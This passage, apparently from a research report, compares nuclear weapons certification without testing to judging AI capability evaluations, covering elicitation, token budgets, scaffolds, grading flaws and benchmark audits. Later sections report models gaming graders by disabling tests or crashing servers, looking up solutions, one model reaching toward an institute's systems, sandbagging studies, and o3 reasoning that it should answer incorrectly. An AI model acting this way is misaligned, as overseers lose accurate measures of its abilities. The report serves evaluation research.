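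The program also gave designers smaller experiments and much more powerful simulations to practice on. From about 2000, they developed formal methods for stating what they knew about a weapon, what they did not know, and how much the gaps might matter. These methods made explicit some of the senior designers' unwritten knowledge, and the statisticians who worked on the methods gained influence at Los Alamos.

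McNamara concluded that MacKenzie and Spinardi had been partly wrong. Almost fourteen years after the last test, many of the most experienced designers had gone, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the weapons, and the laboratories were recruiting again. She thought the skill belonged to a community rather than to individual experts, and could survive in a new form as long as the community had work to do and a reason to do it. Later writers have kept MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea but given it a smaller role. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons program, along with changes to its materials and institutions.

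### Judgment without tests, or judgment inherited from testers

The United States has now certified its weapons for decades without a nuclear test, but this does not settle whether judgment comes only from testing. For most of that time, the people certifying the weapons had either worked on tests or learned from colleagues who had. Most of the weapons were also designs that had already been tested, and designers could compare their simulations with the old results.

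The handover from one generation to the next is still fairly recent. A designer who joined at 27 and completed the ten years of training just as testing stopped would be about 71 in 2026. The laboratories are only now coming to depend almost entirely on people who never took part in a test, and soon the people teaching new designers will not have taken part in one either. If each generation passes on less judgment than it had, the loss would be hard to see this early.

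A decline in judgment would be hard to see in any case, because a certificate records what designers believe. Designers at Livermore told Gusterson that they were confident because their experiments and simulations gave consistent results and because they agreed with one another. But people who share training and software can also share mistakes, as the testing pause that began in 1958 suggests. A senior designer told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a simulation program was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced that his judgment was excellent.

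The designers still get some correction from experiments. The government paid for several tools to replace testing, including Livermore's laser, the National Ignition Facility. In 2012 the Department of Energy complained that the laser's experiments were producing less energy than simulations had predicted. The facility's former director had forecast that it would reach "ignition" by the end of that year, and he was wrong by a decade. The modelers learned from these failures that their models were wrong. The laser therefore replaces part of the feedback that nuclear tests used to provide, though on a related problem.

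Kidder had wanted to end testing, but he was dissatisfied with how the laboratories maintained weapons without it. He had expected them to replace old weapons with identical copies, which would have required little judgment. Instead, they refurbished weapons in ways that gradually changed them, and relied on their scientists to say that the changes were safe. Kidder and Richard Garwin, another physicist who had long advised the program, thought this approach depended too much on expert judgment and wanted to reduce the need for it.

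The record is therefore only limited evidence against the strong claim. New designers who had never run a test could do the job well enough to satisfy their colleagues and the government, after years of training by people who had. Nobody has shown that they could do it without learning from people with test experience, or how often the new designers are right.

### Three physicists and a library

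One experiment looks like a better challenge because its participants had no experienced designers to learn from. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, Livermore's predecessor, employed three physicists with recent doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics. The laboratory wanted to know whether such people could design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

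The organizers kept the three physicists away from other staff so that they would get no feedback, not even "raised eyebrows", according to a report by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory. After three years the physicists had a design that the laboratory considered credible, as the National Security Archive (2025) recounts from newly declassified papers. Nobody built the bomb, but at the end of a lecture tour a Livermore weapons designer finally told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

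The result is evidence that people can learn something important about weapons design from reading. Nautilus concludes that the real obstacle for a new nuclear state was access to materials, not know-how. But the physicists produced only a paper design, so the experiment left out the stage at which much of the tacit skill would have been needed. The Soviet scientists had started with a detailed description of a bomb and still needed years of practical work.

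The experiment also tested whether novices could produce a design, not whether they could judge one. The three had to wait for experienced designers to tell them whether their design was any good. Those designers reached a verdict without building anything, which suggests that people with experience can assess a plan from its documents. But nobody ever checked the verdict, so we don't know that they were right. The experiment also cannot show whether three equally bright novices, trained to review designs instead of making them, would have reached the same conclusion.

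Foreign Policy In Focus quotes a Los Alamos manager saying that his colleagues knew how to design new weapons but did not know how to certify old ones as they aged. He was defending the laboratory's request for new facilities, so he had reason to stress the difficulty. If he was right, years of designing weapons had not taught people everything they needed to judge aging ones, and running AI evaluations might likewise not teach people everything they need to judge them.

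### What carries over to AI evaluations

A complicated nuclear test could take years to prepare, occupy hundreds of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. Designers needed judgment largely because they could run so few tests. An AI evaluator can often repeat a test within days, so an official who doubts a score of four out of forty may not need fine judgment about whether the elicitation was good. She can ask for another run with a better scaffold. Somebody still has to decide what to change and when to stop trying, but they can correct a poor guess a few days later.

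A new regulator is less at risk of losing an old skill than of never gaining one. This makes the Los Alamos remedies harder to copy than they look, because they all depended on veterans who could annotate the records, give the lectures and question the students. A regulator would have to hire such people from the companies or institutes that run evaluations. The weapons laboratories' experience suggests that those few could then train others who had not run tests themselves. The training would probably go out of date faster, though, because AI models change faster than the weapons in the stockpile.

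The danger of growing confident without being corrected is the part of this history that best applies to AI evaluations. Officials who read report after report and never learn which ones misled them could end up like the young designers of 1960, trusting their conclusions more each year without good reason. Because AI tests are cheap, the regulator could have its reviewers write down what they expect a second test to find, then pay for the test and show them the result. Weapons designers could not do this after 1992. But a second AI test would correct reviewers less reliably than nuclear tests had corrected designers, because people seldom disagreed about whether a nuclear test had succeeded, while a second AI test may have the same weakness as the first.

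Experience also does not remove a conflict of interest. In 1993, when 22 current and retired leaders of Los Alamos met to discuss its future, one of them predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please someone in Washington. The speaker also suggested that, without tests, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found no dissent from this in the record of the meeting. AI developers who evaluate their own models have a lot of hands-on experience, but they face the same temptation to approve their own work.

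## How running an evaluation teaches people to spot weak elicitation

Weak elicitation makes a test score understate what an AI model can do. Evaluators learn to recognize it by repeatedly changing the setup, running the test again and seeing whether the score changes. US nuclear weapons designers lost their main source of this kind of correction when nuclear testing stopped in 1992.

### The elicitation loop

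METR set out the process in guidelines it published in 2024. Evaluators begin with the basics. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, let it reason before it acts, and give it a command line and some way to keep track of long tasks. Then they go round a loop:

1. Run the model on a set of practice tasks.
2. Read the transcripts of the attempts that failed.
3. Decide why each one failed.
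4. Change the prompt, the tools, the scaffold or the training to remove the most important causes.
5. Run the practice tasks again and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, score the model on test tasks kept out of the loop.

Evaluators may stop once they have dealt with every easily fixed fault and worked on all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, working on the five most important is enough. METR also warns that a practice score far above the test score suggests the evaluators have fitted the setup too closely to the practice tasks, and that a low success rate even on the easy tasks suggests poor elicitation.

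METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in an AXRP interview (*AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, 2024) that an ordinary benchmark is usually just a set of data. She thinks of an evaluation as more like a protocol, in which removing misleading failures is part of the test.

### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

Step 3 takes the most judgment. METR sorts failures into three groups, and evaluators handle each differently.

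Spurious failures have little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix would remove them on almost any task. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions. METR also counts refusals as spurious failures, because a little further training is likely to remove them. Evaluators should fix spurious failures even when they appear in the final test.

Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce these failures on the practice tasks but not correct any that still occur in the final test.

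A failure is a trade-off when evaluators could easily fix it on one task, but the same fix might hurt performance on others. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it uses up its token budget before finishing. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might cause careless mistakes on others. METR lets evaluators either fix trade-offs in the final test or work on them only during practice.

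An evaluator who blames the model for a bug will understate the model's ability. METR warns in its *Autonomy evals guide* that treating real failures as spurious may overstate that ability.

METR put some of this sorting into words. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot a spurious failure that comes from a model's habits, such as waiting for approval from a user who doesn't exist. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. A model that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks probably has a correctable habit, while one that errs in both directions may be unable to judge difficulty. A reviewer could apply both tests to the transcripts without ever having run an evaluation, which counts against the strong claim.

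Predicting which failures more work would fix is harder, and for this METR relied on what its staff had noticed in practice. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expected.

### Changes since 2024

In July 2025 UK AISI announced a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Staff choose a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both what worked and what failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. But the institute treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms", which staff develop together with help from a working group. It also found that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. NAAIMES leaves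 the design of scaffolds to more specialized guides.

Evaluators have also become more systematic about reading failures. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) is a joint guide by staff from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organizations. In its worked example, a model attempted forty hacking challenges ten times each and scored unexpectedly low. The evaluators read a few transcripts and found the model declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but missed many refusals because models phrased them in so many ways. They then defined four categories, from earnest effort to persistent refusal, had an AI model sort the transcripts, and checked its labels against human ones.

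The evaluators eventually turned a hunch into a written procedure that others could use, but they only opened the transcripts because the score surprised them. Someone who didn't know what score to expect would have had no reason to look. People can learn what to expect by testing similar models, though a careful reader could also look up other models' scores on the same challenges.

Even with better tools, experienced outside evaluators still take some of what developers tell them on trust. METR based the risk assessment in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* partly on the model's recorded reasoning and partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the model's expected capabilities.

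### From 40 to 54 percent

Suppose a regulator restricts any model that passes at least half of a set of 50 tasks. In the first run a model passes 20, or 40 percent, and the developer reports that it is below the threshold.

An evaluator then reads the 30 failures. In 21 of them, the model seems to have made a serious attempt and got it wrong. Of the other nine, three had cut-off instructions, four ended in refusals, and two ran out of tokens. She fixes these problems and reruns the nine tasks. The model now passes all three that had cut-off instructions, three of the four it had refused, and one of the two that ran out of tokens. This raises its total to 27 tasks, or 54 percent, which reverses the conclusion. The first report could have described the tasks and grading accurately and still given no sign of these problems.

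The new score also depends on disputable decisions. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to count a spurious failure as a success without rerunning it, which would give 29 passes, or 58 percent. If the evaluator had left the refusals as failures, the score would have been 48 percent, keeping the model below the threshold. Leaving them as failures might be right if the regulator wants to know what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but not if it is worried about criminals who would bypass the safeguards.

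Rerunning only failed tasks can raise the score but never lower it, so a careful evaluator would also rerun some of the other 21 failures with nothing changed, to see how many pass by luck. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so 54 percent is too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

*Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes how the lab used its transcript-reading tool on InterCode, a set of hacking tasks. The tool showed that OpenAI's GPT-4o was trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised the model's score from 68.6 to 78 percent.

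In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI examined its own results from 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. Staff first read failed attempts at ten of the tasks, noticed refusals, and then counted them. One model had not engaged with the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts. It had typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The model's pass rate showed none of this. Staff did not fix the problem and rerun the evaluation, so they could not tell how many more tasks the model would have solved.

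### How much the token budget matters

In March 2026 UK AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether common token limits were too tight. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at some of its private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, so a single long run is cheap, but the total cost grows with more tasks and repeats.

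A follow-up, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured the effect in human working time. The institute estimated the longest hacking task a leading model could complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the hardest ones first. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a limit that was once generous can become misleading.

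The effect is much weaker on some other kinds of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models on five sets of tasks outside hacking, allowing far more tokens than published tests usually do.

| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
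| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gain varied greatly between models. Command-line work and software repair gained little because published tests already allow large budgets. On the medical conversations, even more than six hundred times as many tokens made almost no difference. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running its code.

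McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first submission, depending on the tasks. On the expert questions, the gain was 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 9 when they did not. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much feedback is realistic, since a criminal usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while a patient may not learn for months whether medical advice was right.

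### How much the scaffold matters

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require a model to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a full plan before starting. Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold.

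The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56 percent with the simple loop and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater. For GPT-5.5 on the same questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was only 6 points.

Some of the 28-point gap may come from the tools, because the simple loop had a web browser while the others had a search tool and a text editor. But scaffolds with identical tools could also give very different results. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did much worse on the easier questions when it planned everything first than when it used the planner, actor and rater.

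Starace nearly missed half of the largest gap, which was for Opus. Anthropic's service had been returning an error code that the testing software could not read, which ended many of the Claude runs with the two more elaborate scaffolds. The gap was 14 points when those runs were counted as wrong answers, and 28 after Starace removed them.

Other evidence suggests that a better-engineered scaffold may bring no gain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR was underrating models by using its own general-purpose scaffolds. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. When the results were resampled to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold about half the time, and Codex beat it about one time in seven. Neither difference was statistically significant.

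Nobody could have learned the size of these gaps by reading about the scaffolds, but experience was not a reliable guide either. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, yet on the harder questions Opus gained the most. The prediction that planning first would help with files was also wrong. An evaluator who has learned what works for one model may therefore be wrong about the next. The more lasting lesson is probably to try a second setup before believing a low score, which a regulator could require.

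### What a reader could catch

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a claim about a model's ability that omits the elicitation details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Reporting those details would help with some of the faults above much more than with others.

| Fault | Report that states the setup | Transcripts | New run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget too small | Gives grounds for suspicion | Show attempts stopping at the limit | Shows how much was missed |
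| Instructions cut off | No sign | Show the missing text | Shows how much was missed |
| Refusals | Visible only if the developer counted them | Show most of them | Shows how much was missed |
| Missing software | Rarely visible | Show error messages | Shows how much was missed |
| Better scaffold available | Names the scaffold used | Give hints at most | Needed to find out |

Readers can spot a token budget that is too small more easily than other elicitation faults. UK AISI wants evaluators to publish a curve of scores at different token budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the model could probably have done better with more tokens. An official could learn to read such a curve in a few minutes, so recognising that a test was too short need not require experience running evaluations.

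The curve can still mislead her. When METR's researcher tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the curve had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, but rerunning the test with 32 million barely changed the result. A flat curve can mislead too, because it may reflect a limit on time or on the number of steps, as McFadyen and colleagues point out. The curve is most useful for deciding when to ask for another run.

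Someone judging an evaluation needs the transcripts to spot cut-off instructions, refusals and missing software, but doesn't obviously need to have run a test. UK AISI's staff found refusals by reading transcripts and counting. A transcript may also show a model losing track of its plan, but only a new run can show whether a scaffold with a rater would have caught the mistake. This is the strongest case for giving a regulator access to testing, though the regulator could pay someone else to do the run.

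### How evaluators learn whether their elicitation is good

METR's guidelines suggest several ways for evaluators to check whether their elicitation has missed much.

Evaluators can check an elicitation procedure by running all of it on a reference model, an older model whose abilities they already know well. If the model scores far below what they expect, the procedure is probably at fault. This check should catch gross errors, but passing it is only modest reassurance. Newer models make better use of large budgets, so a setup that draws out everything an old model can do may miss much of what a new one can do.

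Another check is to have a second team try to beat the score. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators first declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and don't think another team could do much better, and then find out whether they were right. Transluce did something similar when it raised GPT-4o's score on InterCode. METR tried and failed to beat its own results using Claude Code and Codex. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because both teams may have missed the same thing (the experimenter's regress).

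Evaluators can learn to spot weak elicitation by practicing on models with a hidden ability that researchers have already measured. The researchers build a model that does badly in ordinary testing but regains its full performance when given a key, so they know what score a perfect evaluator would get. Other evaluators, without the key, try to recover as much of the ability as they can. The difference between the two scores measures how far their elicitation fell short. Tests of an ordinary model can't measure this, because its full ability is unknown.

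How well an elicitation method works varies widely between models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that one test model reached 58 percent accuracy when shown five worked examples, while another reached only 27 percent. After one form of further training, the first model reached 39 percent and the second 55 percent. An evaluator who had practiced on only one of these models would have chosen the wrong method for the other. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a newer technique that recovered 99 and 94 percent of the hidden ability in two models but only 44 percent in a third.

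UK AISI ran a harder exercise, in which evaluators also had to work out which models were sandbagging, which means hiding their abilities by underperforming on a test. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one of the institute's teams built five models, some of which sandbagged, and another tried to tell them apart using ten detection methods. According to Jordan and Joseph, who summarized the work, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Five models are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the second team worked at a testing institute and could examine the models directly, so hands-on access was not enough to tell them apart.

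The exercise was more encouraging about elicitation than about detection. According to FAR.AI's page on Sid Black, one of the researchers, further training reliably restored the full performance of the sandbagging models. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, which made it a poor way to tell the two apart. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know how much a model can do.

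These practice models are an imperfect substitute for ordinary ones. Their builders hid an ability that was already there, whereas an ordinary model may need a better scaffold or a longer run before anyone sees what it can do. Skill at recovering hidden abilities may not carry over to ordinary models. But because the builders know what each practice model can do, they can grade anyone's judgment of it. They could give the transcripts to reviewers who have never run an evaluation, ask which models could have scored higher, and compare the reviewers' answers with those of experienced evaluators.

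## How running an evaluation teaches people to spot flawed grading and misleading scores

A score can be wrong even when the elicitation was good, because graders can fail correct work or pass incorrect work. Models also sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task. Even when the grader works properly, a score can mislead, for example because the model had already seen the answers. Evaluators often notice these faults when a result looks odd, and then read the transcripts to find out why.

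### Programs, AI models and people as graders

The simplest graders are programs that compare the model's answer with a stored one. If the program requires an exact match, it will fail a model that writes "4" when the stored answer is "four". If it only checks whether the answer contains the right word, such as "Canberra", it will pass "the capital is not Canberra" and a list of every city in Australia. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes these errors in a checklist for people who build or use benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks that come with their own graders.

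For programming tasks, the grader usually runs tests on the model's code. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete repair passes, while others check for things nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from a widely used benchmark of real software faults whose tests relied on a function called "get_annotation". The instructions never mentioned that name, so a model could repair the fault correctly and still fail because it used a different one.

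Graders that fail some correct solutions and pass some incorrect ones can make models look more alike than they are. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve examined 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and found that the graders failed 24 percent of correct solutions and passed 8.5 percent of incorrect ones. At those rates, a model that solves 80 percent of the tasks would score about 62 percent, and one that solves 50 percent would score about 42 percent, so the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 20. These figures are rough because Datacurve used an AI model to decide which solutions were correct, and the company also has a competing benchmark.

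AI models that grade open-ended answers make other kinds of mistake. Dubois and colleagues warn that these graders can favor long answers and answers written by themselves or similar models. They may also give a different verdict when they judge the same thing twice. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI judges rule twice on the same 378 moves in a wargame. The second ruling changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when the judges started from a rulebook figure they could adjust, and 14 to 16 percent when they decided freely. A panel of four judges disagreed with the rulebook on 40 moves, yet the total number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. Epstein has not tested whether AI judges do the same when grading evaluations, but the result shows how a steady pass rate could hide many doubtful verdicts.

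Human graders disagree too, so Dubois and colleagues recommend several raters for anything subjective, preferably ones who don't know what result the researchers expect. But even several careful experts can overlook the same flaw. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI kept 500, many of which still had serious flaws.

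### Audits of benchmarks

OpenAI found the remaining flaws after progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The best model was failing 19 percent at the time, so faulty tests and instructions may have accounted for much of the apparent room for improvement.

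The engineers in both reviews worked by reading. The second group was larger and also had a list of problems that a capable model had repeatedly failed to solve. Somebody had to run the model to get that list, but the engineers who used it did not need to run it themselves. An outsider could have seen from published scores that progress had slowed, but not why.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also started from odd scores. They studied τ-Bench Airline, in which one model acts as an airline's customer service agent and another plays the customer. They looked for tasks that almost no model passed, and tasks that more capable models failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then read the transcripts without seeing the original verdicts, and the researchers checked each doubtful task by hand. They found faults in 25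 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the stored answer conflicted with the airline policy the model had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, where the score is the chance that a model succeeds five times in a row. The two averages imply that models scored only about 1.6 percent on the faulty tasks, so evaluators had learned almost nothing about the models from half of the benchmark. Readers could not have known this from the average alone. With scores for each task, they could have found the tasks with unusual scores without running anything, but they would still have needed the transcripts, the policy and the stored answers to see what was wrong with them.

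The τ-bench benchmarks also had a fault that raised scores. Some tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline does not allow anyone to change, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that used no AI model and always returned an empty answer passed 38 percent of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. If evaluators always reported the score of an agent that does nothing, any reader could spot this fault.

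Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in the grading and seven had flaws in the tasks. On KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, weak tests raised scores by 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100 percent without completing any task. The researchers used the checklist to look for weaknesses, then ran experiments to confirm and measure them. This is evidence that people can find serious flaws by examining how a benchmark works, although the checklist drew partly on the researchers' experience of building benchmarks.

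Even experienced evaluators can choose a bad benchmark. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It had checked whether models had memorized the solutions but had not yet audited the tasks. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with a human supervisor confirmed 200 of them, and engineers working in groups of five confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. These reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find flaws in the other 445.

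### Cheating in CAISI's past evaluations

By 2025 several groups had caught models exploiting loopholes in evaluations. *Background*, by CAISI, the US testing center, mentions that METR had seen models alter the code that scored them, and that users of SWE-bench Verified had found models reading later fixes in a project's history. CAISI decided to search the transcripts of evaluations it had already run.

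CAISI had too many transcripts for staff to read, so it built a review tool, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Three AI models reviewed each transcript. They received a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what did and did not count as cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the cases with an average rating of at least 5. Staff then checked by hand every case of successful cheating that they reported.

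CAISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the evaluators had built it. The model did not have to break a stated rule or intend to deceive anyone. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, divided the cases into solution contamination, where the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the grader without doing the intended task.

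| Benchmark | How models cheated | Kind of cheating | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Searched the internet for flags and published solutions | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Crashed the server without using the intended weakness | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

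The percentages count only attempts that succeeded through cheating, and they are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. For example, all the models that CAISI examined for this tried to guess flags on Cybench, but none guessed correctly.

CVE-Bench had the highest rate because its grader checked for an effect, not how the model had produced it. In one task, the model had to exploit a particular flaw that would put the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server random data until it stopped responding, which the grader counted as a success. CAISI reports that several other models found shortcuts on the same few tasks.

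A cheating rate like this can change how models rank. Suppose a model scores 30 percent, with 4.8 points of that coming from cheating. About a sixth of its successes are then false, and its real score is 25.2 percent. A rival that scores 27 percent honestly would rank below it despite being the better hacker. If cheating accounted for only 0.3 points, as on Cybench, one success in a hundred would be false, and the first model would still rank higher after those successes were removed.

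An average can also hide a larger effect on one model. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, producing about 2,500 transcripts. It found grader gaming in five of them, or 0.2 percent. All five came from OpenAI's o4-mini and raised that model's score by one percentage point.

CAISI's staff found the cheating only by going back to search for it after running these evaluations, partly because most of it was rare. Someone who read 20 random Cybench transcripts would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing a successful cheat. The chance was about 63 percent on CVE-Bench, where even a short reading session could have exposed the problem.

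Some of the causes were visible without any transcripts. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI admits that it had never told models not to look up solutions on Cybench, or that they had to use the specified weakness on CVE-Bench. A careful reader of the instructions might have noticed both gaps. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access. It has since rewritten its rules and now runs its coding evaluations without internet access too. An official who knows about these loopholes can check whether a report describes such precautions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, states that the group blocks network access and deletes the later history of each project.

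Cheating has since become a larger problem for evaluators. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in about 14 percent of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one case, a setup error had made a task impossible, and a security alert revealed that the model had tried to reach the institute's systems from an outside service. UK AISI now reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those scores.

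Once evaluators have found the cheating, they still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable, but it published all three, so a reader with no testing experience can see how much the estimate depends on how cheating is counted.

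### Answers that the model already knows

When a model looks up an answer during a test, the transcript shows the search. Evaluators can measure the effect by blocking the source and running the test again. According to CAISI's background page, the company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, and saw scores fall by about 15 percent. If the model learned the answer in training, evaluators may have no search to find or source to block.

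OpenAI first suspected this kind of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's audit had identified as almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had such a setting, a detail the model had apparently learned from the release notes.

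OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, using up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of both from only a task's identification number. Anyone with access to a model can ask it such questions without running the evaluation, but OpenAI became suspicious because its audit had shown which tasks should have been nearly impossible.

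Someone who sees only the score could at most notice that the tasks were public before the model's training ended. That is a reason to doubt the score, but it does not show that the model used what it had seen. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes HackDetect, an auditing method in which an AI judge looks separately for evidence that the model had access to withheld material, that it used the material, and that this changed the score.

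Sometimes a model scores higher than a benchmark's grading errors should allow. If Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro are right, a model that solved every task correctly would score only 76 percent, because the graders would wrongly fail the rest. The best models reached 80.3 percent. Thirty tasks are too few for such a small gap to prove anything, but there was other evidence of a problem. The Decoder reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' history.

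### Models that a provider runs badly

Evaluators often access a model through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers, and some providers run models badly. The research group Epoch AI considers provider faults the biggest source of errors in evaluations, especially for new models. It tested several models on the same 198 difficult science questions through different providers. GLM-4.6 scored around 80 percent through two providers and below 40 percent through two others, according to figures in The Decoder.

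Some providers returned empty answers or cut answers off early. Others refused requests when too many arrived at once, or set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the request still failed after three retries, though it normally avoids doing this in the scores it publishes. Part of the gap therefore comes from questions the model never answered.

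In one case, a setting that controls how hard a model should think did not reach one provider correctly, so the model performed equally well at the low, medium and high levels. An attentive reader could notice this if a report gave all three scores. With a single score, the reader would need to know the provider and have a result from elsewhere for comparison. Evaluators look for such faults by trying to reproduce a known score before they trust a new one. This takes practical work, but a regulator could require evaluators to do it without doing it itself.

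### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. It might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise carry out, or hide an ability by deliberately giving wrong answers, which look the same as honest mistakes in the results. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

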